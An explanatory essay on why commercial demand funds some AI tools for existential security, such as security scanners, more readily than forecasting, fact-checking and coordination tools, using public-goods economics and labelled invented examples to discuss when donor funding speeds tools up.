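# How Commercial Demand Affects Which AI Tools for Existential Security Get Built

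## The tools and the claim about who pays for them

An existential-security tool is an application of artificial intelligence (AI) whose makers hope it will lower the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilization. These tools include software that finds weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do, monitoring systems that detect new pathogens early, programs that forecast political and technical events, and software that might one day help rival governments reach an agreement and check that both sides keep it. Some are already in use, while others are little more than rough ideas.

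AI tools for existential security differ in who is likely to pay for them. A bank will buy software that keeps thieves out of its accounts because it loses money when they get in. It is harder to name the customer for a system that checks public claims for everyone who reads them. Several people who write about AI risk have concluded that markets will build some protective tools promptly and leave others to donors, so the tools a society gets will depend more on what can earn money than on what the society needs.

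### Three clusters of tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) sorts the most promising tools into three clusters: epistemic, coordination-enabling and risk-targeted. The paper is meant as a roadmap for people who want to reduce existential risk. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI.

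Epistemic tools help people or groups find out what is true or likely. The roadmap's examples are forecasting systems, fact-checking systems (including ones that rate other AI systems' truthfulness) and AI that assists with philosophical questions. The idea is that people handle a new danger better if they see it coming, and that a forecaster with a good enough track record could lead rival parties to expect the same things. One existing example is FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to forecast and answer other hard questions. Its funding is already mixed. Lukas Finnveden reported in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid FutureSearch to develop tests of how well AI systems forecast.

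Coordination tools help parties negotiate, make commitments or verify that an agreement is kept. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have in mind cases where local incentives prevent an outcome that every party would prefer, as when AI developers would all rather go slower if the others did. An automated negotiator could search a large space of possible deals and process each side's secrets without revealing them. An AI inspector could check treaty compliance without leaking information.

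Fewer products exist for coordination, and the nearest well-known one is Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements and the software maps where opinions divide and overlap. Strictly, Polis is a deliberation tool, since it helps many people discuss a question and see where they agree but doesn't produce a signed agreement. The two kinds of tool are closely related, though, and Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) puts software that finds a group's points of agreement under the same heading as automated negotiation. Donors pay for some of this work. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks starting on coordination and epistemic tools. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that relies partly on machine-written summaries, the results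 included a survey of more than 1,000 Americans about AI using a new version of Polis.

Risk-targeted tools each address one specific danger. They include security tools, meaning software that protects computer systems, AI models or data from attack. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank on science and technology policy, gives an example. Google built an agent called Big Sleep to search software for security flaws, and it found one in SQLite, a widely used free database program. Only attackers knew about the flaw and they might soon have exploited it, but defenders patched it first.

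The same cluster also includes pathogen monitoring and automated AI safety research, which have different payers. Any organization with a network to defend might buy a security tool. Early warning of a pandemic protects whole populations at once, and governments usually pay for it. Automated safety research may depend mainly on how an AI company divides its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accordingly treat winning over company leaders and governments as a way to speed up such tools. IFP put funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) at roughly $100 million a year in 2025, and that research's share of published AI papers at around 2%. We can therefore infer very little from a flourishing cybersecurity market about whether anyone is supporting the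 rest of the cluster.

### Five terms

Commercial demand is what buyers will pay for a product out of their own budgets and for their own benefit. It includes a ministry's spending on software to protect its own network, but not a foundation's funding of a fact-checking site open to all.

A public good is something that is hard to keep people from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published forecast comes close because readers who paid nothing can repeat it, and it is no less useful to the next reader.

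An externality is a benefit or harm of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of refrigerators. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. The change made kitchens safer for buyers but damaged the ozone layer for everyone on Earth. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when Google pays to find a flaw in SQLite and so protects many people who have never paid Google for the service.

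The last two terms describe ways to pay for something that commercial demand would not cover. Push funding pays for development whatever the result, as the fellowship stipends do. Pull funding pays only for a result, for example through a prize or a guaranteed purchase. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention that where a lack of good data holds up a tool, a prize for better benchmarks (standard tests of performance) might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

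### The claim in four steps

The argument that commercial demand skews the supply of existential-security tools has four steps:

1. Tools differ in how much their makers can earn from them.
2. Private investment follows those earnings.
3. Donors cover only part of what private investment leaves out.
4. The resulting mix of tools differs from the mix that existential security needs.

Neither the Forethought roadmap nor IFP's writing contains the argument in quite this form, and both are more cautious than a short summary suggests. In the roadmap, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect valuable applications to appear not long after they become feasible, and they find it hard to imagine speeding up an important one by decades. But they add that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work." They think applications that are fashionable or have obvious economic value might be sped up by a few weeks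 or months, and others by many months or even years. Weak commercial incentives are one reason they give for the longer delays, but an application may also be hard to envision or face some other constraint. They do not say in the roadmap that epistemic and coordination tools are the neglected ones, although in an appendix they advise investing in whatever the market rewards poorly.

IFP makes a somewhat stronger version of the claim in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of proposed AI projects in science and security, most of them published in August 2025. IFP argues that many benefits of AI may not come quickly, "or at all", under existing commercial incentives, because some applications create public goods and some research is risky and needs a lot of money up front. One of its examples is an epistemic tool, AI that automatically repeats published scientific studies to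 see whether the results hold up. IFP grants that leading AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but warns that in the worst case the risk to the public could be far larger than that incentive.

The collection suggests that the market leaves gaps even in security. IFP chose projects that it considers unlikely to happen by default under commercial incentives, and three of the seven in its original security group aim to protect software or AI models. One would give defenders a lasting advantage in cybersecurity, another would rewrite vulnerable open-source code at scale, and the third would secure American AI against hostile states. A company will pay to protect its own servers, but it is less clear that anyone will pay to repair free code that thousands of companies share. That depends on whether the toolmaker can charge the people who benefit.

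Epistemic tools are also a mixed case. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published about a year after the roadmap, judges that the quality of the underlying models has become much less of an obstacle than it was two years earlier, and that the tools are increasingly held back by a lack of development work. It is fairly confident that several unbuilt applications could be very useful today. For forecasting, however, it says the appetite to invest probably already exists. The first step of the argument therefore seems sound in general but unreliable as a rule about whole clusters of tools.

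The second step, that investment follows earnings, has an exception, because commercial demand for one thing can pay for the development of another. IFP itself gives examples. Google worked on language understanding because better search results sell more advertising, and that work led to the transformer, the design used in almost all of today's leading AI models. The chips that run those models descend from hardware for video games. Finnveden made a related point in 2024, warning donors not to duplicate work that companies have huge incentives to do anyway, such as building better agents, because much of the improvement in AI's ability to reason and forecast will come from that work. A general-purpose assistant that checks claims well would be an epistemic tool even though nobody had invested in it as one.

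It is also unclear whether these tools need donors at all. *AI for societal decision making*, Zershaaneh's post introducing an article by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists as one pitfall that the tools might have been built anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that a few hundred people should work on them for now, because the field is immature and it is uncertain which work will prove useful.

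The fourth step is the hardest to check, because it needs some independent idea of the right mix of tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer their three clusters as a guess at the priorities, say the sorting is not definitive, and do not rank the clusters. If information security mattered far more than the other priorities, a market that favoured security tools would be producing roughly the right mix. It is also unclear whether more of every tool would be better. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

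It also matters that the claim comes from sources with ties to philanthropic funders. The Future of Life Foundation, which paid the fellowship stipends, supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the roadmap, and IFP offers to connect people whose proposals it selects with philanthropic funders. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and people who fund neglected work are naturally the ones who notice the neglect. But the roadmap bases its case on reasoning about incentives and gives no investment figures for its clusters, so it doesn't show how much money each has actually received.

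### Why timing matters

A protective tool may be worth much less, or nothing, if the danger arrives first, whereas a year's delay in most other products usually does only modest harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt rest much of their case on this difference. When AI is improving quickly, the available systems can become much more capable in a few months, and a small push may be enough to change whether a dangerous capability or its remedy appears first.

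Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that AI systems able to break into hospital software become widely available in month 12, and that the market alone would produce an automatic repair tool in month 15. A grant that speeds up the tool by four months delivers it in month 11, before the attacks begin. If the market would have delivered the tool in month 6, the same four months would gain far less. In practice, a one-month margin would be too short because, according to a footnote in the roadmap, the systems that depend on a new capability must also be built in time.

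The policy of holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating the ones that make people safer is older than the current debate about AI. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces its name, "differential technological development," to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Nielsen's history of aviation helps explain why commercial demand may be slow in these cases. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets supply safety well, he argues, when the risk to customers is immediate and visible, and firms often anticipate the reaction and make a product safe before the first sale. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, spread thinly or hard to measure. He uses the term "non-market parts" of safety for the safety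 that is not profitable for firms to supply in the short term. If demand for protection from a danger that could end civilization formed only after the first disaster, as in the Comet case, it would come too late.

How much lead time a tool needs depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, IFP thinks the AI capabilities that automate attacks can also be quickly used for defence, so accelerating defensive tools may be enough. It may not be enough in parts of biosecurity, where vaccines and air-disinfecting lamps take a long time to deploy compared with the speed of the worst pandemics, so IFP would also control who can obtain the dangerous technology. If that is right, delay does the most harm in an area where private customers are also hard to find.

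Acting early can also waste money. IFP's example is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Proving the security of all the software that runs critical infrastructure would be ruinously expensive today but could suddenly become affordable as AI gets better at programming, so money spent on it now would largely be wasted. IFP recommends using the interval to track what AI can do and to clear other obstacles, such as slow government software procurement, which would delay automated repair of critical code however good the tools became.

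## Economic theory: which protective tools can charge their users

Appropriability, *a*, is the fraction of a product's total value that its maker can collect as revenue. If a tool's yearly benefit to everyone it affects is V, a company deciding whether to build it compares *a*V with the cost, while someone who cared about all the people affected would compare V with the cost. A tool whose cost falls between *a*V and V can therefore be well worth building and still attract no company.

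An invented example shows how wide the gap can be. A security scanner costs $5 million to build and saves each of 500 firms $40,000 a year. Its maker charges them half the savings. A public record of who makes reliable claims, covering politicians, companies and commentators, also costs $5 million and is worth $2 a year to each of 20 million people. Its maker asks for $2, and only 0.5% of them pay.

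| | Security scanner | Public reliability record |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $5m | $5m |
| Beneficiaries | 500 firms | 20m people |
| Value to each, per year | $40,000 | $2 |
| Total value per year | $20m | $40m |
| Payers and price | 500 firms at $20,000 | 100,000 people at $2 |
| Revenue per year | $10m | $200,000 |
| Appropriability | 50% | 0.5% |

The scanner recovers its cost in six months. The record would need 25 years, even ignoring running costs, and a maker who borrowed the $5 million at 5% would owe $250,000 a year in interest, more than the record earns. So a company builds the scanner and nobody builds the record, although the record is worth twice as much.

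The outcome depends on two of the invented numbers, the share of beneficiaries who pay and the cost of building the record. If 12.5% of beneficiaries paid, the record would recover its cost in a year. If software-writing AI cut the building cost to $100,000, the record would recover its cost in six months with the same few payers. Low appropriability stops a tool only if the tool is also expensive to build or run.

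The record itself is plausible. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests building a tool that compares government agencies' claims about spending and performance with published data.

### Benefits that reach people who do not pay

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard account of public goods in 1954 and put their definition into equations in 1955, in a passage reprinted in KEI's *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions. Two people's portions of a private good, such as bread, add up to the total, so X = X₁ + X₂. Each person has the whole of a public good, so X₁ = X and X₂ = X.

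A private good, such as a loaf of bread, is worth producing if one buyer values it above its cost, whereas a public good is worth producing if everyone's valuations together exceed its cost, even when no single person's does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100, and if neither pays, both get nothing. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station is never built, though both would gain by splitting the cost.

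A government could tax people according to how much they value the station, but people would then have a reason to understate that value. Samuelson, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955), summed up his result as the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach the best outcome. He also described the pure public good as an extreme case and thought that much of what governments do is a blend of public and private goods.

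People free ride less than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A student who puts in €1 gets 20 cents back, so a selfish student gives nothing. Yet contributions usually total 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group, although they fall when the game is repeated. By comparison, the 0.5% in the example looks pessimistic. But the students sit in one room, and according to the encyclopedia, social norms and altruism probably work better among neighbours than across a country or the world.

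Some makers of public goods fund them by charging for a private good tied to them. Any passing ship could once use the light from a British lighthouse, but ships also needed space in a port, and they paid their lighthouse dues there. The makers of a reliability record could publish it for free and sell a related private service, such as detailed due diligence for banks. If 50 banks paid $100,000 each, the revenue would cover the record's cost in a year. For this to work, some group must want a private version enough to pay for it.

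Sometimes a protective tool has no willing buyer because the organization that would have to install it is the one it might embarrass. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI system that compared the Post Office's public statements with its internal records might have exposed the fault early. The accused would have gained most, but they had neither access to the records nor a budget for software.

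### Information that anyone can copy

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and concluded that competitive markets would not produce enough of it. Invention is risky, its results cost the same to produce however many people use them, and their owner can rarely control who uses them.

Owners lose control of information because copying it is cheap. A buyer can resell it or give it away, so the owner may be able to sell it only once. The owner can instead keep it secret and use it, but someone else might be able to use it better. Patents help only partly. Arrow imagined tests showing that some metal withstands high heat. Full protection would require payment from everyone who used the metal for that reason and from any inventor whom the result led to test similar metals, and no patent office could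 keep track of all those uses.

The reliability record has this weakness to a severe degree. Once its makers publish that a minister's spending claims have been wrong seven times out of ten, any newspaper can repeat it, and most readers will never visit the record. A scanner also produces information, the location of a flaw, but knowing about a flaw in one bank's private code doesn't help another bank, and the first bank needs a new scan whenever its code changes. When thousands of companies run the same free program, however, the scanner's findings are as easy to copy as the record's. This is why shared open-source code is a gap in security even though the security industry has many paying customers.

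The maker could put the record behind a password. This would make it a club good, meaning that people who don't pay can't use it, even though their use would cost nothing. But if only the 100,000 payers see the record, its value to the public falls from $40 million a year to $200,000. Arrow made the general point that an inventor who charges for information keeps some people from using it. That loss defeats the purpose of a tool meant to raise the whole public's level of knowledge.

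Arrow also noticed that buyers have trouble deciding what to pay for information, because they don't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost." He suggested that they might go by the average value of similar information in the past. A forecaster with a long record can therefore sell subscriptions, while a newcomer with better methods may not be able to.

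He expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results serve only as inputs to other inventions. The closest equivalents among epistemic tools are test sets that measure how truthful AI systems are, since people use test sets only to build or judge something else.

A bias remains even if the law protects the inventor perfectly. In an invented example of Arrow's model, suppose an industry makes a product for $60 a unit and sells 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*. An inventor who cuts the cost to $40 can charge a royalty of at most $20, because firms would otherwise go back to the old method. The price stays at $60, 40 units sell, and the inventor collects $800, which is the whole gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to zero earns most with a royalty of $50. The price falls to $50, 50 units sell, and she collects $2,500, but buyers gain another $450 that she cannot collect. Arrow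 took this as a tentative sign that markets are biased against major inventions. The model is about cheaper production of ordinary goods, so it applies to protective tools only by analogy.

### Tools that are worthless until the other side adopts them

Coordination tools face another obstacle, which has little to do with copying. For example, two rival AI companies might consider a system that lets each verify that the other is keeping an agreement about safety tests. Installing it would cost each company 2 units, and each would gain 10 if both installed it. In this invented table, company A's result comes first in each pair.

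| | B installs | B does not install |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs** | 8, 8 | −2, 0 |
| **A does not install** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Bob was better off not paying whatever Sally did, but Company A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B installs, A should too, because 8 is better than 0. If B does not, A should also stay out, because 0 is better than −2. Both outcomes are stable, so the companies may remain stuck in the worse one even if neither is trying to free ride. If A thinks B will install with probability *q*, installing is worth 10*q* − 2 to A on average, so A installs only when *q* is above 20%. If installation cost 6, *q* would have to be above 60%. A vendor that has no customers yet can therefore be unable to sell at any price worth charging, even though each company would pay up to 10 if it were sure the other would install.

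Vendors can work around this problem. Forethought notes that a tool for finding collaborators is worth less while few people use it, and suggests starting in small niches. It also mentions dominant assurance contracts, in which the organizer promises early joiners their money back plus a bonus if too few others join. If the vendor refunds the 2 units and adds a bonus of 1, a company that installs alone ends up with 1 rather than −2. Each company is then better off installing whatever the other does, so both install and the vendor never pays the bonus.

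The contract works only if a company that goes first risks nothing but money, because a refund cannot restore the secrets of a company that has opened its records to an automated inspector. The table also assumes that a company gains nothing by staying out while its rival installs. Suppose instead that B can gain 9 by racing ahead once A has bound itself to be careful. B then prefers to stay out even when it is certain that A will install, because 9 is better than 8. If the same is true of A, the companies are in Bob and Sally's position. A money-back offer no longer helps, because each company would rather stay out if the other joins. The vendor would need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law or a penalty for leaving the agreement.

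Businesses that merely want to trade are usually in the first situation, while rivals over dangerous technology may be closer to the second. Forethought similarly sees clear commercial incentives for faster and cheaper facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking. It is less optimistic about adoption by governments and whole societies, and about confidential monitoring, which may need large investments up front while its benefits are spread widely. Monitoring may still have a commercial route, though. Forethought guesses that early uses could include financial audits that don't expose a company's accounts and proof that suppliers behave ethically. Businesses already pay for both kinds of assurance, so tools for inspecting treaty compliance might develop from commercial auditing tools.

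### Quality that the buyer cannot check

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can disappear when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what is for sale. In its model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer and should change hands.

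But buyers cannot see the quality. At a price of 2, all owners offer their cars, the average quality is 1, and buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best cars withdraw, average quality drops to 0.75, and buyers will pay only about 1.13. At any price *p*, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no car sells.

Many epistemic tools resemble used cars in that the seller knows more about their quality than the buyer does. A customer buys an AI fact-checker to avoid checking facts herself, so she can't judge its verdicts without doing that work. Its maker has run private tests and knows how often it fails. Because customers can't tell careful makers from careless ones, careful makers can't charge more. As Akerlof pointed out, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, whose average reputation it improves.

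Akerlof's result depends on sellers knowing more than buyers about quality. He also worked out the case where neither side can judge an individual car, and found that they do trade. If average quality is 1, owners will sell at a price of 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5. A new kind of tool might therefore sell quite well at first, with problems starting once its makers have test results they don't share.

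Guarantees, brand names and licences are Akerlof's examples of how markets cope with uncertainty about quality. They work best when customers find out fairly soon whether a product was good, but with rare dangers that takes far too long. One system might put the annual chance of some catastrophe at 1% and a rival might put it at 5%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 82% if the first is right and 36% if the second is. That record would favour the first system by a factor of only about 2.3, which is less evidence than a weather forecaster gets in a few months.

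Both parties must believe that an arbitration tool is neutral. Forethought expects people to need a lot of confidence that an automated arbitrator is impartial before they let it decide anything important.

The lemons problem can also affect security products, because a buyer who suffers no break-ins can't tell whether the software prevented them or nobody attempted any. A scanner is easier to sell than most security products because the customer's engineers can confirm the flaws it reports the same day.

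### Security tools that protect only their buyers

The difference in profitability between security and epistemic tools shrinks further when an attack harms people other than the buyer. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do. He observed that computer users who would gladly spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using their machines to attack someone else. In the later retrospective *Security Economics*, Anderson reported that the European Union had adopted proposals from studies in the field he helped to start.

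Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb gave the standard account of what a firm will spend in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm faces a probability *v* of a successful attack, which would cost it *L*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability to S(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to maximize its expected net benefit:

[*v* − S(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

A firm should keep spending on security until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of S, the function relating this spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of *vL*, the expected loss without the spending.

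One of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions shows where the bound comes from. If each additional dollar removes a constant fraction *k* of the remaining risk, then S = *v* × e^(−*kz*) and the best amount to spend is *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. With *m* = *kvL*, spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(*m*)/*m*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *m* = *e*. The firm spends little or nothing when security spending is very ineffective, and needs to spend only a little when it is very effective. But Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the bound is not universal, because a function meeting Gordon and Loeb's original conditions can justify spending up to half of the expected loss.

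The formula for a firm's best security spending includes only the firm's own loss. Another invented example uses the model's other family of risk functions, with S = *v*/(1 + *z*/100,000). Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance of a successful attack from *v* to S, so the first $100,000 halves it. A firm with a 50% chance of losing $2 million does best by spending about $216,000, which leaves a 16% chance of a successful attack. If the attack would also cost the firm's customers $6 million, the best amount counting everyone's losses is about $532,000, which would cut the chance to 8%. The firm still spends $216,000 because it doesn't bear its customers' losses.

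The gap becomes enormous with catastrophic harm because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 million faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that thieves steal something from its computers and use it to cause $10 trillion of damage. The company's expected loss is $100,000 a year, so under the 37% bound it would spend at most $37,000 to prevent the theft. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion a year.

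Externalities can also make firms buy too much security. A visible defence that only diverts the attacker to a neighbour is worth its price to the buyer but doesn't reduce the total number of attacks.

Non-payers' gains from security could also reverse the ranking in the opening example. If each protected firm's customers also saved $60,000 a year, the scanner would be worth $50 million a year, more than the record's $40 million. The record would still go unbuilt, but it would no longer be the more valuable tool. Anyone who claims that the market favors the wrong tools has to count what non-payers gain from security as carefully as what they gain from better information.

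### Forecasts that buyers keep to themselves

Some epistemic tools sell well because knowing something first is profitable. A grain trader who learns a week early that a harvest will fail can buy before the price rises. If that earns her $1 million, she will pay a large part of it for the forecast, provided her rivals don't get it too. Copying is much less of a threat to the seller here, because the trader has her own reasons to keep the forecast secret. She can also check its quality, since prices will show within weeks whether it was right.

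The market may even invest too much in such forecasts. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that much of what a well-informed trader gains comes from whoever took the other side of the trade. If the news arrives a week early and no farmer or miller can act on it in that time, the trader gains $1 million without any benefit to society. Other people may still learn something, because her purchases push up the price, which everyone can see. Arrow also observed that using information tends to reveal at least part of it.

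This creates a commercial incentive to improve forecasting methods in general, and a model that predicts harvests well may also predict other things well. A trader has no such incentive to forecast the end of civilization, because no one could settle the trade afterward. She might pay for forecasts of earlier events that could lead to it, such as an outbreak that would close ports or a new export ban, as long as those events move prices while markets are still open.

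### What models of the direction of innovation predict

Arrow mainly asked whether companies invest enough in invention overall. The claim about existential-security tools is about whether they divide that investment well among different inventions. Low appropriability does not by itself distort that division.

In a simple model, research on tool *i* yields a value proportional to V*ᵢ* times the square root of the money spent on it. A planner who wanted the most total value would divide the money so that the last dollar did equal good in each field. Companies divide it so that the last dollar earns equal revenue, which depends on *aᵢ*V*ᵢ*. With the figures from the opening example, the planner spends four times as much on reliability records as on scanners, while the companies spend 2,500 times as much on scanners as on reliability records. If both tools had an appropriability of 5%, the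 companies would spend too little on each, but they would divide the money as the planner does. The distortion comes from the ratio between the tools' appropriability, which is 50% for scanners and 0.5% for reliability records. Its size also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With a cube root in place of the square root, the companies would spend about 350 times as much on scanners.

Much of the theory comes from Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), in which inventors favour technologies whose products command a high price or that many people will use. Both effects depend on what customers pay, so a tool with twenty million readers who pay nothing does not have a large market, and a shortage of treaty-verification tools does not raise their price if nobody is bidding for them. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) showed how differences between sectors in profit margins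 and external effects can push innovation in the wrong direction, and argued from evidence on health care, energy and automation that this distortion can be large.

Companies competing for the same discovery can also choose badly. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), found that competition puts too many researchers on the most valuable problems even where private and social payoffs agree. A simplified, invented example shows why. Ten teams can choose between a problem worth $100 million, another worth $30 million, and many worth $10 million each. One team is enough to solve any of them, and when several work on the same one, each is equally likely to win. Each team considers its own chance of winning but not how much it lowers the others' chances. Eight teams therefore end up on the largest problem, expecting $12.5 million each, and two on the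 next, expecting $15 million each. None would gain by switching to a $10 million problem. Together they produce $130 million of value, compared with the $210 million they would have produced if one team had taken each of the two large problems and the other eight had each taken a different small one.

A popular kind of security tool could attract too many startups in this way, even if every rival tool could charge its users just as well. If crowding is the main problem, helping epistemic tools earn more money would not solve it, and some of the new companies would crowd into the most lucrative epistemic tool.

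Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus combined the two problems in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017). In their model, firms race toward easy projects because a rival may finish first, and neglect projects whose value lies mostly in later inventions that others will build on them. They concluded that ordinary patents and prizes cannot in general correct the direction of research, because the right reward for one invention depends on the value of the inventions that nobody made. A funder therefore needs some idea of how much the unbuilt tools would be worth.

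These models all assume that money or researchers that go to one field are not available to another. If the engineers who write security software would otherwise have built deliberation tools, a boom in security sets deliberation back. It may not if they would otherwise have worked on advertising, or if the boom draws new people into protective work. The models also treat inventions in different fields as separate, but a better general-purpose language model lowers the cost of building both a scanner and a reliability record. Once the record costs little enough to build, its $200,000 a year covers that cost, and a funder need only pay to keep the record accurate and persuade people to trust it.

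## What early funding changes if the market would act later

Low appropriability explains why companies neglect some tools, but a donor also needs to know how long the neglect would last. If a company would have released the same tool a month after the donor's version, the donation makes the tool available one month earlier. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a tool arrives because of a given payment. It can be zero even if the funded team does excellent work.

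### How a grant can fail to matter

Companies may already have filled the best openings, leaving a donor to choose among ideas that those companies passed over, sometimes for good reason. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) lists this among several possibilities.

Donated work can also displace commercial work. Suppose a company would have put five engineers on a tool, but assigns only two after learning that a donor is paying three people to build the same thing. Five people still do the work, so the tool arrives no sooner. The donor has in effect freed three of the company's engineers for other projects, which may have nothing to do with safety. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that market responses like this may keep returning a tool's development to the course it would have taken without the donor, unless the donor goes on paying.

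Automation can make the work quick to repeat. If ten programmers finish a tool in month 6 and AI could write the same tool in a week by month 12, the donor's funding has made the tool available about six months earlier. New models can also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. This is especially likely for scaffolding, the code and instructions programmers add to a particular model to help it do a task well, because the next model may not need it.

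Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think early funding can still be worthwhile despite these problems, since the market might take a year or two to adjust. They think accelerating a tool can help if it arrives at a crucial time, even if its lead disappears soon afterward, or if the lead is reasonably persistent. For example, a forecasting service that opens eight months early can collect eight more months of questions and outcomes, and its makers can train the next version on them. If every maker instead starts over from the newest general model, the lead ends with the next release.

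Their main advice is to choose tools that the market rewards poorly. They also suggest work that AI will be slow to take over, such as work that needs human input or biological experiments, and datasets that will still be useful when the models change. Finally, they suggest demonstrating that a tool is valuable so that others invest in it. That can work when companies have overlooked a paying customer, but it can't do much for something like the public reliability record, because most of the people it helps will never pay.

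### A tool due in month 18

Suppose a company would ship a tool that detects forged official statements, and the danger is AI that can forge them convincingly. The company would ship it in month 18, but a grant brings it forward to month 10, so the counterfactual acceleration is eight months. The table compares this case with one in which no company would ever build the tool.

| Danger arrives | A company would ship in month 18 | No company would build it |
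|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Late either way, but the grant cuts the unprotected period from 12 months to 4 | Late, but the grant ends an unprotected period that would otherwise continue |
| Month 14 | The tool is 4 months early instead of 4 months late | The tool is 4 months early instead of absent |
| Month 24 | In time either way, with 8 extra months of use | The tool is 14 months early instead of absent |

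In the month 6 row, the value of early funding depends on the kind of danger. If forgeries keep coming for years, getting protection eight months sooner helps. If the danger is a single forged message that starts a war, a tool that arrives in month 10 is too late, as one in month 18 would be.

If a tool helps only when it is ready before the danger arrives, the grant changes the outcome when the danger arrives between the tool's release date with the grant and its release date without it. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 60 months. The grant for the commercial tool then has an 8/60 chance, or about 13%, of changing the outcome, compared with 50/60, or about 83%, for the tool that no company would build. The case for early funding therefore depends heavily on the advice to look for poorly rewarded tools.

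Even if no company would build the tool, someone else might eventually do so. If AI becomes good enough by month 30 for a volunteer to write it over a weekend, the grant makes a difference only between months 10 and 30, and the probability that it matters falls to 33%. That is still two and a half times the probability for the commercial tool's grant, down from more than six times.

The time people take to adopt a tool delays the whole period in which early funding makes a difference. If newsrooms and ministries take nine months to start using the detector, the grant protects them from month 19, whereas the company would have protected them from month 27. The grant no longer helps in time against a danger in month 14, but it becomes decisive against one in month 24. A donor who looks only at release dates could pick the wrong project.

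A grant might also bring the danger forward. On LessWrong, a reader of Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* objected that good research is largely a matter of judging what is true, so AI systems that judge better will be more capable in general. In the example, the grant would achieve nothing in time if it also moved the danger from month 14 to month 9. The reader doubted that the trade-off was one for one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the effect is very small for peripheral tools such as automated negotiators, which might even slow AI slightly by drawing talented people away from it. For tools that automate research, they would count any speed-up of AI as a downside.

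All these calculations depend on the estimate that the company would have finished in month 18. Nobody can check that date once the donor's tool is out, and the company's earlier announcements may have been optimistic. Donors therefore have to guess the size of their effect both before and after the grant.

### Finnveden's guidelines from 2024

Lukas Finnveden gave similar advice in his August 2024 post for Forethought. He thought it was easy to improve AI's forecasting and related skills in the short run, but expected much of that work not to matter after a couple of years. Better-funded companies would overtake some of it, so he warned against duplicating their work. The rest would become obsolete because of what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the repeated finding that methods that can use more computing power overtake methods built on human expertise. For example, Finnveden did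 not expect future forecasting systems to follow hard-coded steps, so a program that takes a model through a fixed checklist would probably not last.

He preferred benchmarks because a good test can motivate developers for a long time and show AI companies and governments what the systems can do. He also liked software that automatically writes forecasting questions and later looks up the answers, which would produce large amounts of training data for anyone with the computing power to use it.

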